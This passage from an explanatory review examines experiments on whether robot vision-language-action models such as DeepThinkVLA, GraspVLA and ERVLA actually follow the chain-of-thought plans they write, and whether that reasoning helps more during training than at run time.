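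Changing only the reasoning lowered performance by 20.8 points, much less than the 47.8 points that correct reasoning restored. The two ways of measuring the reasoning's influence give different results here, as in Pearl's example of the drug and the aspirin. A correct instruction may partly compensate for wrong reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments swapped names on different schedules, and the 38.0 points could partly reflect confusion from receiving two conflicting texts.

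The objects in the image matter too. Trinh and colleagues observed five trials in which the robot was told to turn on a stove but its reasoning named another object. In two trials, that object was cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot moved toward it and failed the task. In the other three, the named object wasn't in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove as instructed. Five trials can only suggest a pattern, but this one would make sense if the network searches the image for whatever its text names.

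Karnik and colleagues tested the same robot model and reached a much less favourable conclusion. When they used their second model to correct its reasoning, the accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its task success rate barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. In 100 further trials, they replaced the reasoning altogether.

| Reasoning supplied | Success |
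|---|---|
| The robot's own | 86% |
| Correct | 89% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The replacements changed 19% to 27% of the gripper's commands, so the text had some effect, but the arm didn't move as the new text implied.

The results probably conflict partly because the tasks differed. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct and used a mixture of tasks, many of them with scenes that narrow down what to do. In Trinh and colleagues' earlier tests, swapping objects in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on the ten tasks that share a scene, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets. The text therefore matters most when the image doesn't determine the goal.

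The written plan also seems to matter more for which object the robot handles than for when its gripper opens or closes. When DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way during the next ten movements in only 9.0% of cases. It moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in 76.1%. Delay may explain some of the last figure, since a robot may write "grasp the cup" well before it reaches the cup. But delay doesn't easily explain why, when DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

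Other robots can depend far more on the text they write. Trinh and colleagues describe a study that gave a model called GraspVLA an instruction for one task and reasoning from another. The model completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

### Leaving the text out

Writing out a plan is slow, so engineers have a practical reason to ask whether a robot needs to do it at run time. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) tested three explanations for why writing plans helps: learning to write them improves the network's internal representations, the text makes the movements easier to learn, or the extra words let the network do more computation.

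One policy, trained with the reasoning randomly removed from some examples, could act with or without writing out its reasoning. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, it succeeded in 89.4% of trials without writing, compared with 90.8% for a policy that always wrote. Training first on reasoning and then on actions alone also raised success by 5.4 points over a policy that never saw reasoning. Showing the reasoning during training without training the network to produce it added 2.9 points. Meaningless extra tokens lowered success by 3.8 points, which counts against the idea that the network just needs more room to compute.

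*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) extends this approach with reasoning for 978,743 robot recordings. Its robot, ERVLA, also trains with some of the reasoning removed and writes none when it acts, yet it succeeded in 86.9% of trials under changed cameras, lighting and layouts. In separate tests, training on descriptions of movement raised success by 4.1 points, while training on statements of the goal alone lowered it by 1.2. The researchers conclude that reasoning is useful for training, not only when written at run time. Fast-WAM similarly benefited from learning to predict video, though it generated none while acting.

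In driving, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) similarly reports that removing the written reasoning barely changed planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them a lot. The researchers propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a step in planning. That may be true of the models they tested, but Alpamayo 1.5's response to edited text shows that it isn't true of every driving model.

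A policy that does well without generating text may still follow its text when it generates some. Chen and colleagues' policies performed similarly with and without text on LIBERO-90, where the tasks are few and the reasoning varies little, so a network can learn to do without it. In more varied tasks with a real robot arm, generating text improved performance. Without it, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or bumped into obstacles. This fits Trinh and colleagues' finding that the text has the most influence when the robot could reasonably go for several things.
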